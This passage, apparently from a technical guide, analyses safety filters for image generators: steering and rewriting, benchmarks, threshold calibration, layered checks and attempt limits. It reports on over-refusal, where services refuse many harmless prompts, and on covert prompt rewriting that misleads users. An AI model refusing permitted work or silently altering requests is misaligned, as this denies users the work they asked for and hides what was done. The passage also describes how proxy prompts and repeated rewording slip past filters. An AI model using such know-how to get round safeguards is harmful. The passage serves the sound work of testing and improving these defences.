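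The projection also can't remove an association that only the image network has learned, such as the one between "my hero" and Mario.

OpenAI avoided this problem in DALL·E 3 with a different kind of steering. When the image checker flagged a racy picture, the service ran the prompt again and used a classifier to push the denoising away from such pictures. OpenAI reports that in a test designed to provoke unintended racy pictures, only 0.7 per cent of prompts still produced one with the launch version. This method doesn't depend on a list of words, but it does need a classifier that recognises the forbidden content.

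### Safety, meaning and cost

The figures below come from different tests, except those for VALOR and SAFREE, which use the same set of sexual prompts. The match score is the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt, multiplied by 100. The undefended generator scored 26.7 on that shared set.

| Response | Unsafe pictures | Loss of meaning | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None from refused prompts | No picture | None |
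| VALOR | 32.1% to 7.3% | Match score 27.7 | 0.6 to 2.5 seconds |
| SAFREE | 32.1% to 7.8% | Match score 21.7 | About 1.1 seconds |
| DiSCO | 32.9% to 18.8% | Match score 4.7 to 5.6% lower on harmless captions | 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt |
| SAGE | 30 to 68% of unsafe pictures made safe | 1.2 to 7.5% of flagged harmless pictures altered | One more text encoding per token |

VALOR and SAFREE were about equally safe on the shared prompts, but VALOR's pictures matched the text much better. VALOR even scored higher on this match than the undefended generator, which would be odd if Zhao and colleagues had compared the pictures with what users originally typed. They may have used the rewritten prompts instead, in which case the score doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted.

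SAFREE's results also vary a lot between laboratories. Prompts from one attack method succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time in its developers' tests, but 52.6 per cent of the time in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The running times are easier to compare. VALOR more than doubled the time per picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4 when it used the slowest language model, but added little on slower generators. SAGE encodes the prompt again for every content token, so a 200-token prompt needs 200 extra encodings. *InGuard* leaves this time out of its estimate of the steps saved. DiSCO is too slow for interactive use. On the fast generator Flux, it took about 190 times as long to correct one prompt as to generate one picture.

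### Telling the user

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called OpenAI's prompt rewriting "essentially a stealth moderation system". A user who asks for Mario and gets a generic plumber may conclude that the generator is bad at drawing Mario, or keep rewording a prompt that the service will change again.

Rewriting can also worsen results for users who request nothing forbidden. Researchers at UC Berkeley randomly assigned 1,891 people to use DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with automatic rewriting. The rewriting removed nearly 58 per cent of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*.

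The reply to the complaint, that the rewriting isn't secret, holds only for services that show users the revised prompt. OpenAI described the rewriting when DALL·E 3 came out, and both OpenAI and Microsoft return the revised prompt to the developer, but people using an app see it only if the developer chooses to show it.

A short notice, such as "We can't draw Mario, so we drew an original plumber instead," would meet most of the objection. A notice matters even more for steering, which produces no revised text to inspect. It does reveal what the filter caught, just as a refusal does. For cartoon characters, that seems a minor drawback compared with misleading ordinary users, who far outnumber the people trying to evade the filter.

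Correcting a request makes most sense when the forbidden element is incidental and a useful picture remains without it. If the request is entirely for extreme gore, any safe version would be a different picture, and a plain refusal is more honest. *InGuard* divides requests roughly this way. It steers a request for a protected character unless the prompt is also too sexual or gory.

An operator should also limit how many times the service corrects a single request, because each new attempt produces another image and so another chance for forbidden content to get past the image checker.

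## Testing a filter and setting its threshold

The rates in the preceding sections come from tests with different prompts, thresholds and judges, so an operator can't choose a filter by comparing them. To run its own test, the operator needs a set of unsafe prompts, a set of harmless ones, a rule for setting the threshold and an estimate of how many live requests are unsafe.

### Where unsafe test prompts come from

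*Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced the I2P (inappropriate image prompts) collection in 2022. Its 4,703 prompts come from Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with the prompts behind them. The collection contains the prompts of the top 250 pictures found for each of 26 keywords on seven subjects such as violence and hate, without duplicates.

Lexica's search matches keywords to pictures rather than prompts, so I2P contains many prompts that read innocently. An automatic check for abusive language classed only 1.5 per cent of the dataset's prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures from I2P prompts 39 per cent of the time. I2P is therefore the closest thing here to a ready-made set of proxy prompts, though it doesn't cover protected characters and all its prompts come from users of early Stable Diffusion models.

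For *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues drew on several larger collections of user prompts. They removed duplicates, had language models vote on each prompt's category and ended up with 70,000 prompts, of which 2,669 form the test set. Of those, 1,787 cover toxic subjects and 646 cover public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. The remaining 236 are neutral descriptions of people that test a generator for bias, so anyone scoring a prompt filter should leave them out.

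*T2I-RiskyPrompt* takes its 14 categories from the usage policies of seven services and companies. It collects 12,251 prompts, uses GPT-4o to polish the wording, removes near-duplicates and checks the categories by hand. It then generates images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and human reviewers remove every prompt whose images lack the intended content, leaving 6,432 prompts. The paper reports that 74 per cent of the images from its prompts are risky, compared with 32 per cent for I2P and 51 per cent for T2ISafety.

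However, the polishing makes the prompts less like the messy ones users write. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is 86 for T2I-RiskyPrompt but about 2,600 for the other two collections. This difference can affect test results, since DiffGuard's error rates changed a great deal when only punctuation and capitalization were altered.

RevGen, the benchmark in *InGuard*, consists of 10,000 test prompts that a model wrote by describing real pictures. They include 2,400 sexual prompts, 2,104 gory ones and 2,499 that name one of the five protected characters. To limit repetition, its makers grouped similar prompts and capped the number taken from each group.

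### Old attacks on new generators

*InGuard* also ran the sexual prompts from six collections through five recent generators. Two of the collections, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, contain prompts that automated searches had tuned against early versions of Stable Diffusion. A third, Six-CD, includes only prompts that produced an unsafe picture in at least four of five attempts. The table shows how often each collection's prompts produced a forbidden picture.

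| Collection | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 | HunyuanImage-2.1 | FLUX.2-klein | InternVL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0% | 44.8% | 60.3% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2% | 2.7% | 25.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| I2P | 16.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| T2ISafety | 16.0% | 12.8% | 19.2% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Six-CD | 46.3% | 26.1% | 55.3% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| RevGen | 64.1% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 30.5% | 47.1% |

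Without a filter, FLUX.2-klein produces a forbidden picture only about once in 80 attempts on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. If a service added a filter and reported 99 per cent safety on those prompts, the filter would have contributed almost nothing. An operator should therefore run the test prompts without a filter first and publish that figure next to the filtered one.

Ring-A-Bell still works on all five generators, but the pictures it produces are very similar. *InGuard* measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains. Ring-A-Bell scored between 12 and 17 on every generator, so a filter that has learned a dozen themes could perform very well on it. RevGen scored 80 on FLUX.2-klein and 59 on Qwen-Image.

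Machine-tuned prompts can also make a filter look better than it is, because their strange wording is easier to detect. GuardT2I did better on these than on the collection of human-written prompts that avoid explicit words, which are the kind ordinary users type.

RevGen is the best of the six for current generators, but its prompts always name the character. To test whether its filter catches "a video game plumber", a service therefore has to write such prompts itself. It could ask several people to describe Mario, generate ten images from each description and count how many show him. Prompts whose count reaches the policy's limit go into the unsafe set. Prompts well below the limit are useful harmless examples because they closely resemble the unsafe ones.

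The test set also has to be large enough. A filter that catches all 300 unsafe prompts in a test set may still miss about 1 per cent of such prompts in the long run, or about 6 per cent if the set has only 50.

### Harmless prompts that look unsafe

Most of the tests described so far took their harmless prompts from captions of everyday photographs. A filter can allow all of those and still refuse a prompt for a Halloween costume or a plumber in a red cap. Testing for over-refusal requires near-misses, harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones.

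Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, assembled 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories from violence to privacy. They started mostly from harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each one into a request for a picture. A request for James Bond's driving record, for example, sounds like an invasion of privacy, but Bond is fictional. Gemini then removed any prompts that had become harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category they judged more than 92 per cent of those that Gemini had passed to be harmless. Finally, the team ran each prompt eight times through an open model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often enough.

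A smaller version, OVERT-mini, has 200 prompts per category, and OVERT-unsafe contains 1,785 harmful counterparts. Cheng and colleagues tested five image services with both sets in 2025.

| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
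| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Cheng and colleagues stress the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and report a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two. But some filters do better on both. The developers' version of DALL·E 3 refused more unsafe prompts than FLUX1.1 Pro or Imagen 3 did, and fewer harmless ones. An operator therefore needs the refusal rates for both kinds of prompt to tell a better filter from a stricter one. In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts (74 per cent) than of the harmful ones (67 per cent).

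OVERT is of limited use for testing a filter against proxy prompts because it deliberately leaves out prompts that look safe but lead to harmful pictures. Its labels describe the request rather than the resulting picture. In the copyright category, a vote of three image-judging models classed between 16 and 25 per cent of the outputs as harmful on four of the five services. If a policy forbids pictures of Mario, some of OVERT's "harmless" copyright prompts belong in the unsafe set, and a filter is right to flag them. An operator should generate the pictures and relabel that category before using it. OVERT also shows how to change the instructions that generate the prompts, so that an operator can produce near-misses for its own policy.

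In October 2026, *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* tested its seven detectors on 1,600 harmless OVERT-mini prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 as the generators. The text classifier flagged 38.4 per cent of the prompts. GuardT2I flagged 32.5 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26.1 per cent with 3.5, while Latent Guard, IGD and Wukong each flagged between 14 and 21 per cent. CSTI, which measures the difference the prompt makes inside the generator, flagged 5.3 and 8.3 per cent respectively, and DAG flagged about 8 per cent with both generators.

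The gap between 38 and 5 per cent probably overstates CSTI's advantage. CSTI and the other trainable methods first adapted to OVERT using 200 of its prompts, while the remaining filters ran as released. The comparison also omits true positive rates at the same settings. DAG had few false alarms here, but it caught only about half of the unsafe prompts in the paper's main test, so it may have had few false alarms partly because it flags few prompts of any kind.

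CSTI also looks only for nudity and violence, so a harmless prompt about something else, such as James Bond's driving record, is easy for it to pass. Its false-alarm rate of 5.3 per cent amounts to about 84 prompts. In the worst case, if all of them were among the roughly 360 prompts about sex and violence, the rate for those prompts would be 24 per cent. That possibility is a reason to ask for results by category.

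Over-refusal also affects image editing. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (November 2026), a study of how image-editing systems combine words and pictures, found that Gemini blocked 14.0 per cent and GPT 11.5 per cent of harmless edits to safe pictures on themes close to a forbidden one.

### Setting the threshold on harmless prompts

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* describes a way to set the threshold with nothing but harmless examples. The operator runs n harmless prompts that played no part in training through the filter and stores their scores. It then flags a new prompt with score s if:

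(1 + number of harmless scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the highest false positive rate the operator will accept. The paper uses n = 200 and α = 0.075. The limit on the top line is then 0.075 × 201 = 15.075, so the filter flags a prompt if at most 14 of the 200 harmless scores are at least as high as the prompt's. The threshold is therefore the fifteenth-highest harmless score, and the filter flags any prompt that scores above it.

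This works because a new harmless prompt, if it is the same sort of prompt as the 200 stored ones, is equally likely to land in any position when all 201 are ranked by score. It therefore has a probability of 15/201, or 7.5 per cent, of landing in the top 15, where the filter would flag it. The 1 in the numerator is the new prompt itself. The rule would hold even a useless filter to the same false positive rate, because the filter's quality affects only how many unsafe prompts it catches.

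The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With a single set of 200 prompts, the true rate will usually be between 4 and 11 per cent, and with 2,000 it will usually be between about 6 and 9 per cent. A small set also restricts how low the operator can set α. With 200 prompts, the left side of the rule can't be lower than 1/201, so the filter flags nothing if α is below about 0.5 per cent. An α of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 prompts.

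This argument assumes that harmless prompts on the live service resemble the calibration set. Photo captions make a poor calibration set if users write about lenses and lighting. Prompts from last spring may be a poor match for October, when harmless requests for fake blood and zombie make-up presumably increase. The best source is a recent random sample of the service's own requests, with the unsafe ones removed by hand. Any unsafe requests left in the sample will score high and push the threshold up.

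Even calibrating on a representative sample controls only the overall rate of wrongly flagged prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless prompts are in English and 10 per cent are in Portuguese. A filter that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the English prompts and 30 per cent of the Portuguese ones has an overall rate of 7.5 per cent, which satisfies the rule. An operator can control the rate in each language by calibrating a separate threshold for each.

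The paper's own results suggest that the assumption fails easily. With the calibrated threshold, the full version of CSTI wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of harmless test prompts, within the limit of 7.5 per cent. Versions that used a single step flagged 15.9, 13.5 and 10.4 per cent. The limit should hold for these weaker versions too, and the figures are averages over five generators. The calibration and test prompts may have differed in some way that affected the weaker versions more, which is a more likely explanation than the paper's, that combining steps reduces wrong flags.

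The main comparison of the seven detectors sets each threshold on the 300 harmless test prompts themselves, instead of using this rule, so that each detector flags at most 15 of them. That is a fair way to rank detectors, but an operator must set the threshold before users' prompts arrive, so the false positive rate in service may differ from the 5 per cent in the table.

### What a flag means at a million prompts a day

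Even a 5 per cent false positive rate produces many false alarms when a service receives many harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 0.5 per cent of them, or 5,000, are unsafe. The first column below is for a filter that catches 95 per cent of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second is for a filter that also catches 95 per cent of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flags a tenth as many harmless ones. The third is for the first filter with a higher threshold, which is assumed for illustration to lower its true positive rate to 70 per cent.

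| Per day | 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 95% caught, 0.5% false alarms | 70% caught, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 | 3,500 |
| Unsafe prompts missed | 250 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 49,750 | 4,975 | 4,975 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 48.8% | 41.3% |

More than nine in ten of the first filter's refusals go to people who asked for nothing forbidden. Achieving the results in the second column requires a better filter, because raising the threshold produces those in the third.

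If 2 per cent of the harmless prompts are near-misses and the filter flags 38 per cent of those, they add about 7,600 false alarms a day. That is more than the total in the second column, and a test on photo captions would never include these prompts.

Published results rarely show any of this because test sets contain a far higher share of unsafe prompts than live traffic does. On a test set where half the prompts are unsafe, the first filter's flags are right 95 per cent of the time. The same filter has an F1 score of 0.95 on that set and 0.16 on the live service. True and false positive rates don't depend on the mix in this way, so an operator should look for those rates and use them to calculate the other measures for its own share of unsafe prompts.

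The share of live requests that are unsafe is hard to measure. People would have to label a random sample of requests and the resulting pictures, including requests that no filter flagged. If 0.5 per cent of requests are unsafe, a sample of 2,000 would contain 10 unsafe prompts on average, but could easily contain 5 or 16 by chance.

### Holding out whole families of prompts

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data. With prompts, this often puts near-copies in both the training and test data. If "a video game plumber" is in the training data and "a plumber from a video game" is in the test data, a correct verdict shows only that the filter memorized the phrase.

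A better test sets aside entire families of prompts, such as every prompt about one character, in one language or from one writer. To check whether a filter can protect a character it wasn't trained on, an operator could leave all prompts for Luigi out of training, then add him to the policy and test on those prompts. *InGuard* keeps all prompts from one source picture in the same split, including the English and Chinese versions, but the same five characters appear in both training and test data. *PromptSafe* (2025), a defence for image generators, left five of I2P's seven subjects out of its training and tested on them.

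A study that skips this step usually reports one high score that nobody else can reproduce. Latent Guard lost accuracy on prompts unlike its training data, and the drop can be much larger for filters that guard chatbots. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the model with the best overall accuracy scored 57.2 percentage points lower on newly written prompts than on public ones, while the smallest drop for any model was 6.5 points. Only 145 prompts were new, so the exact figures are rough, but a 57-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The study suggests that some models had learned the public prompts. The same could be true of filters tested with I2P, which has been public since 2022.

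### Testers who change their prompts

A fixed set of prompts can't represent a user who reads a refusal and tries again. The operator therefore needs testers who know how the filter works, see each verdict and revise their prompts in response. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*'s keyword list did very well on prompts as typed but badly on automatically rewritten ones, a weakness that testing only the original prompts would have missed.

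Many published results lack such a test. *InGuard* lists resistance to deliberate rewriting as future work, and OVERT-unsafe contains only plain requests. A paper that reports high detection on "adversarial prompts" may have used prompts aimed at other defences, as the CSTI paper did, so readers may want to check whether any were written to evade the filter being tested.

The operator should fix the number of attempts in advance and report the bypass rate and the success rate separately after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Cartoon characters such as Mario make good targets for much of this work because testers can try to generate them without producing anything disturbing and can usually tell when they have succeeded. The results may not carry over to gore, so the gore policy needs its own, smaller test.

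### Checking the judge

Tests with thousands of pictures almost always use a model to judge whether each one is forbidden. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of filter. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), three automatic judges were used on pictures from the same group of test prompts, and the average success rates were 51, 12 and 1.5 per cent. The judges detect different things (one detects only exposed body parts), so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that any of them malfunctioned. But a study that reported only the 1.5 per cent figure would make the generator look almost perfectly safe.

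Judges also do best on their developers' own data. Li and colleagues tested one that scored an F1 of 0.94 on its own collection, 0.50 on a second and 0.18 on a third. Another judge's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and 0.50. An operator whose generator produces images in an unusual style will probably see a similar drop.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of the pictures without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include plenty that the judge called safe, since that is where the missed pictures are. The labels give the judge's own true and false positive rates, and with these the operator can correct the result:

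corrected rate = (measured rate − judge's false positive rate) / (judge's true positive rate − judge's false positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 10 per cent of all the pictures as forbidden, and that it catches 90 per cent of the forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The corrected rate of forbidden pictures is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 6 per cent. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports a false positive rate of roughly 9 per cent for its judge. If that judge missed no forbidden pictures, the 39 per cent the paper reported for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would fall to about 33 per cent.

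In *InGuard*'s audit, people agreed with more than 98 per cent of the judge's labels on about 1,000 pictures. Roughly half of the unfiltered pictures were unsafe, so a judge couldn't score that well by always giving the same answer. But the judge model also labelled the prompts, so the classifier and its test may share mistakes that an audit of pictures alone wouldn't find.

### When the generator changes

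A test result applies only to the filter and generator tested. RevGen's 500 prompts for Elsa produced Elsa 22 per cent of the time on one of the five generators and 67 per cent on another. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found risky pictures for 74 per cent of its logo prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for 98 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3, which is much better at drawing lettering. A service that upgraded from one to the other and kept its filter would let more logos through, even though the filter's verdicts hadn't changed. The same problem arises when someone cites a published filter test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a current model.

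The operator should repeat the test after any change that affects the pictures, including a new model, fine-tuning, a new prompt rewriter or a different guidance setting. A text filter's scores and threshold stay the same, but the operator still needs new pictures to determine which test prompts now count as unsafe. Filters that read the generator's internals may also need retraining and recalibration.

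## Running the filter in a service and the limits proved for outside filters

In a public image service, the prompt filter is usually one of several checks, and staff may review some requests after the user has received the image. The operator therefore needs to know how much the filter adds to the other checks, and has to keep them all working as users, policies and generators change.

### The safeguards around commercial generators

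Besides the three checks described at the beginning, OpenAI's safeguards for Images 2.5 examine an uploaded picture and the prompt together, because an edit can be forbidden even when the picture and the prompt are each allowed. For example, "Make the cap red and the overalls blue" is an ordinary request, but applied to a pencil sketch of a moustached plumber, it may produce Mario.

Other safeguards work after the picture exists. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers check conversations, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The company also attaches a record of origin to its pictures in the standard C2PA format and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Both can help establish whether a picture found elsewhere came from the service, though neither stops a forbidden picture.

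In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, 1.09 per cent of forbidden pictures got through with the more detailed model, Sunburst, and 1.41 per cent with the faster model, Flare. The rate for the older Images 2.0 was 1.64 per cent, but neither 2.5 model's difference from it is statistically significant. Some categories are also very small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, and a model that produced no forbidden pictures from 39 prompts could still have a true rate of about 7 per cent. The highest rates, 2.86 and 3.27 per cent, were for prompts about violent and non-violent wrongdoing. These figures describe the previous version, as OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for Images 2.6, released in November 2026.

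The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no over-refusal rate, and the 14.4 per cent rate for GPT-4o's image generation dates from 2025. Without a newer figure, an outsider can't tell whether later versions are better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or only stricter.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation, tested seven models, including two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. On the T2ISafety benchmark, Nano Banana Pro gave safe results in 52 per cent of cases and Seedream in 40 per cent. Both had the most trouble with violent and disturbing content.

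The 52 per cent doesn't show that Google's service is far less safe than OpenAI's, because the prompts and judges were different. A strict judge may account for part of the figure. When *InGuard* ran the sexual prompts from T2ISafety through five open generators with no filter, at most 19 per cent produced a forbidden picture.

Nano Banana Pro tends to modify a risky prompt so that the picture comes out milder. Seedream either blocks the request or draws it, and the pictures that get past its filters are often highly toxic. A prompt that the filter misses therefore does more harm at a service like Seedream's, so the filter there needs a lower threshold for blocking.

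### An inner and an outer guardrail on the same prompts

*InGuard* compared two complete systems on its 10,000 test prompts, using five open-weight generators (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The outer guardrail combined a separate text classifier, mE5, with a checker for finished pictures. The inner guardrail, *InGuard* itself, classified the generator's embeddings, steered the risky ones and checked the latent about halfway through generation.

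A request counts as safe in the table if the user got a harmless picture or no picture. A harmless request counts as disturbed if the system blocked it or noticeably changed a picture that would have been harmless anyway.

| Generator | Safe, no guardrail | Safe, outer | Safe, inner | Harmless disturbed, outer | Harmless disturbed, inner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
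| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The inner and outer systems had nearly the same safety rate on four generators, but on FLUX.2-klein the inner system halved the unsafe share. The inner system also disturbed 57.5 to 73.5 per cent fewer harmless requests and added about 100 million parameters, compared with 371 million for the outer system.

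These safety rates overstate the guardrail's effect because around half of the requests were safe without one. The inner system let through roughly 2.3 to 3.8 per cent of the pictures that would have been unsafe.

Much of the drop in disturbance seems to come from how each system handles flagged prompts. The mE5 classifier by itself flags 8.0 per cent of harmless prompts, which accounts for most of the outer system's disturbance. On Z-Image-Turbo, *InGuard*'s prompt classifier still flags 6.6 per cent, but the whole system disturbs only 2.6 per cent. This is because the system steers most flagged prompts instead of refusing them, and steering often leaves a harmless picture looking the same.

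The two systems also had different thresholds. The outer guardrail refused sexual content from level 3 up, which includes lingerie, while *InGuard* set its own blocking level for each generator. An operator with an outer guardrail could therefore probably recover part of the difference by refusing only the worst prompts and sending borderline ones to a rewriter. *InGuard* didn't test this or separate the contributions of its three components.

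### When two checks miss the same prompts

Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of unsafe requests seem to miss only 1 per cent together, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But the correct calculation is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

The second factor is 10 per cent only if the checks' misses are independent, meaning that the second check does no worse on the requests the first one missed. If it misses half of them, the pair misses 5 per cent. If it misses all of them, the second check adds nothing and the pair misses 10 per cent.

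Proxy prompts can easily stop two text filters from failing independently, because the same harmless wording misleads both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unsafe prompts are proxy prompts, and that two text filters each miss 2 per cent of the plain prompts and 82 per cent of the proxy prompts. Suppose also that an image checker misses 10 per cent of the pictures, however the user worded the request. Each of the three filters then misses 10 per cent overall.

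| Missed by | Plain prompts (of 900) | Proxy prompts (of 100) | All (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text filter | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both text filters | 0.4 | 67 | 68 |
| One text filter and the image checker | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The second text filter lowers the miss rate only from 10 to 6.8 per cent, while an image checker with the same overall miss rate lowers it to 1 per cent. An operator who already has a good text classifier should therefore add a check on the latent or the image before adding a second text classifier, even if the second classifier scores better on its own.

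OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 provides real figures for the same calculation. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 22.8 per cent of the forbidden pictures and the image check missed 12.7 per cent. If the checks were independent, 2.9 per cent of the pictures would have passed both, and 3.9 per cent did. In thinking mode, the prompt check missed 52.2 per cent and the image check 23.1 per cent. Independent checks would have let about 12 per cent through, and the actual figure was 12.5 per cent. The misses were therefore close to independent in both modes.

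That is good evidence for checking words and pictures separately, but the test counts a picture only if OpenAI's automatic grader classified it as forbidden. If the grader and the image check miss some of the same forbidden pictures, those pictures are never counted, and the combined miss rate is higher than it appears.

Checks on different inputs can also fail together for other reasons. If neither check was set up to treat Luigi as protected, a request for him passes both. A service that uses one model to label the training data for its prompt filter and its image checker may build the same mistakes into both. A vague prompt can also produce a vague picture, such as a plumber with Mario's cap and somebody else's face, which is a borderline case for every check.

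False alarms also add up. If two checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless requests, and their false alarms are independent, a service that refuses on either flag will refuse 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of them. A third such check would raise this to 14.3 per cent. To keep the total at 5 per cent with two checks, the operator has to limit each to about 2.5 per cent, and each will then catch fewer unsafe requests.

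The operator can measure all of this by running every check on every test prompt, including prompts that an earlier check flagged. This requires generating pictures from the flagged prompts too, which is feasible for Mario but not for content that would be illegal to produce even in a test.

### Logs, appeals and new concepts

The log should record the prompt, any rewritten version, the score from each check, the final decision, and the versions of the policy, filter and generator. It should also record the random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) so that staff can reproduce a disputed picture. Prompts often contain personal details, so the operator needs rules on who may read the log and when to delete it.

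The most useful entries are prompts that pass the filter but produce a picture that the image checker blocks. Each is a possible proxy prompt, found without a search. In OpenAI's April test, the image checker blocked most of the forbidden pictures that the prompt check missed. If several blocked pictures show Mario and their prompts all mention plumbers and video games, the operator can add that combination to the policy or use the prompts as training examples. Forbidden pictures that pass both checks reach a user, and the operator can find them only through complaints or by checking a random sample.

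Appeals reveal the opposite mistake, which is refusing harmless prompts. Someone whose request for a plumber was refused has a reason to complain, but users who get Mario by accident usually don't. An operator who adjusts the filter only in response to appeals will therefore make it steadily more lenient. Appeals are also an uneven sample, since most people probably reword the prompt or give up. Comparing the share of successful appeals by category is still useful, because a sudden rise for "swimwear" suggests that a recent change to the filter went wrong.

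A reviewer should have the prompt, the rule and the filter's reason. If the policy is about pictures, the reviewer should also generate several from the prompt, if that is legal.

Better detection leaves reviewers fewer flagged images to check. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse that the company introduced in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimates that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

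People still have to check the flags. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The other 28 per cent may include known material as well as mistakes, but a service that automatically closed accounts because of such flags could punish some innocent users.

A film can make a character famous within a week, but a generator trained before the film may be unable to draw the character. If so, blocking the name only causes false alarms. Blocking can become necessary when the operator installs a newer generator or lets users upload a picture of the character for editing. Dating each blocklist entry and recording which generator the operator tested it on helps staff later remove entries that no longer have any effect.

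### Limiting repeated attempts

A limit on attempts helps against users who keep rewording a refused request. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, stopping the user after five attempts instead of fifty cuts the chance that at least one works from 92 to 23 per cent. The limit should count refusals on similar subjects, because a limit on all requests would also stop a designer who makes a hundred harmless pictures in an afternoon.

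Counting refusals is also a problem because false alarms tend to fall on the same people. The underwear seller whose product photographs stopped working would reach a limit of five refusals almost immediately. Temporarily blocking one subject, or slowing the response after each refusal, would harm the seller less than closing the account.

OpenAI applies its strictest published penalties to the gravest category, child abuse material. When someone uses ChatGPT to look for it, the service shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, Newsroom America reports. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Such penalties would be excessive for requests about Mario, because many of the people refused are fans.

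### Replacing the generator

When a filter that reads embeddings or latents has to be retrained for a new generator, preparing the training data takes the most time. At the speeds *InGuard* measured, 5,000 examples for its latent detector take 7 to 39 hours on one graphics processor, and 50,000 take 3 to 16 days. The first stage of training, which uses ordinary photographs, is 48 to 139 times faster per example, so it helps to do as much of the training as possible in that stage.

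The operator should finish this work before switching generators, because the old detector can fail without any visible error. A new generator's latents may have the same shape but values that mean something different, and the detector would still return a score. For a few days before the switch, the operator can send a sample of live prompts to the new generator without showing users the results, and compare the flags with the old system's. Keeping the old generator and its filter available together also lets the operator switch back.

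### When users have the weights

Everything described so far assumes that the operator runs the generator and that users get only its pictures. With an open-weight generator, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy without the filter. The image checker that came with Stable Diffusion was a separate component that could be left out in this way. *InGuard* also leaves the generator's parameters untouched, so it is as easy to remove as it is to install.

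A filter on an open generator therefore protects only the service that runs it and that service's users. A children's drawing site that hosts Qwen-Image can still prevent its visitors from getting gory pictures, whatever other people do with the same model at home. But the site can't keep the generator's behaviour secret. An attacker can generate thousands of pictures with a private copy, and can run the site's filter too if it is public. The operator can make attacks harder by training the filter on private data and not publishing its threshold, though neither change affects what the generator produces.

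To restrict private copies, a developer has to change the generator itself. Fine-tuning the parameters can suppress a concept, but *InGuard* notes that this can also affect related harmless concepts. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, removing unsafe pictures from the training data still left many unsafe outputs, and further training on safe pictures increased their number. Undoing changes to the weights takes more effort than deleting a filter, but users can keep training the model, so the developer can't count on the changes to last.

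### A proof about outside filters

The weaknesses described so far might seem to be engineering problems that a better filter could solve. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no efficient outside filter can solve them. Their main theorem concerns a language model and a filter that checks each prompt before the model receives it. In plain words:

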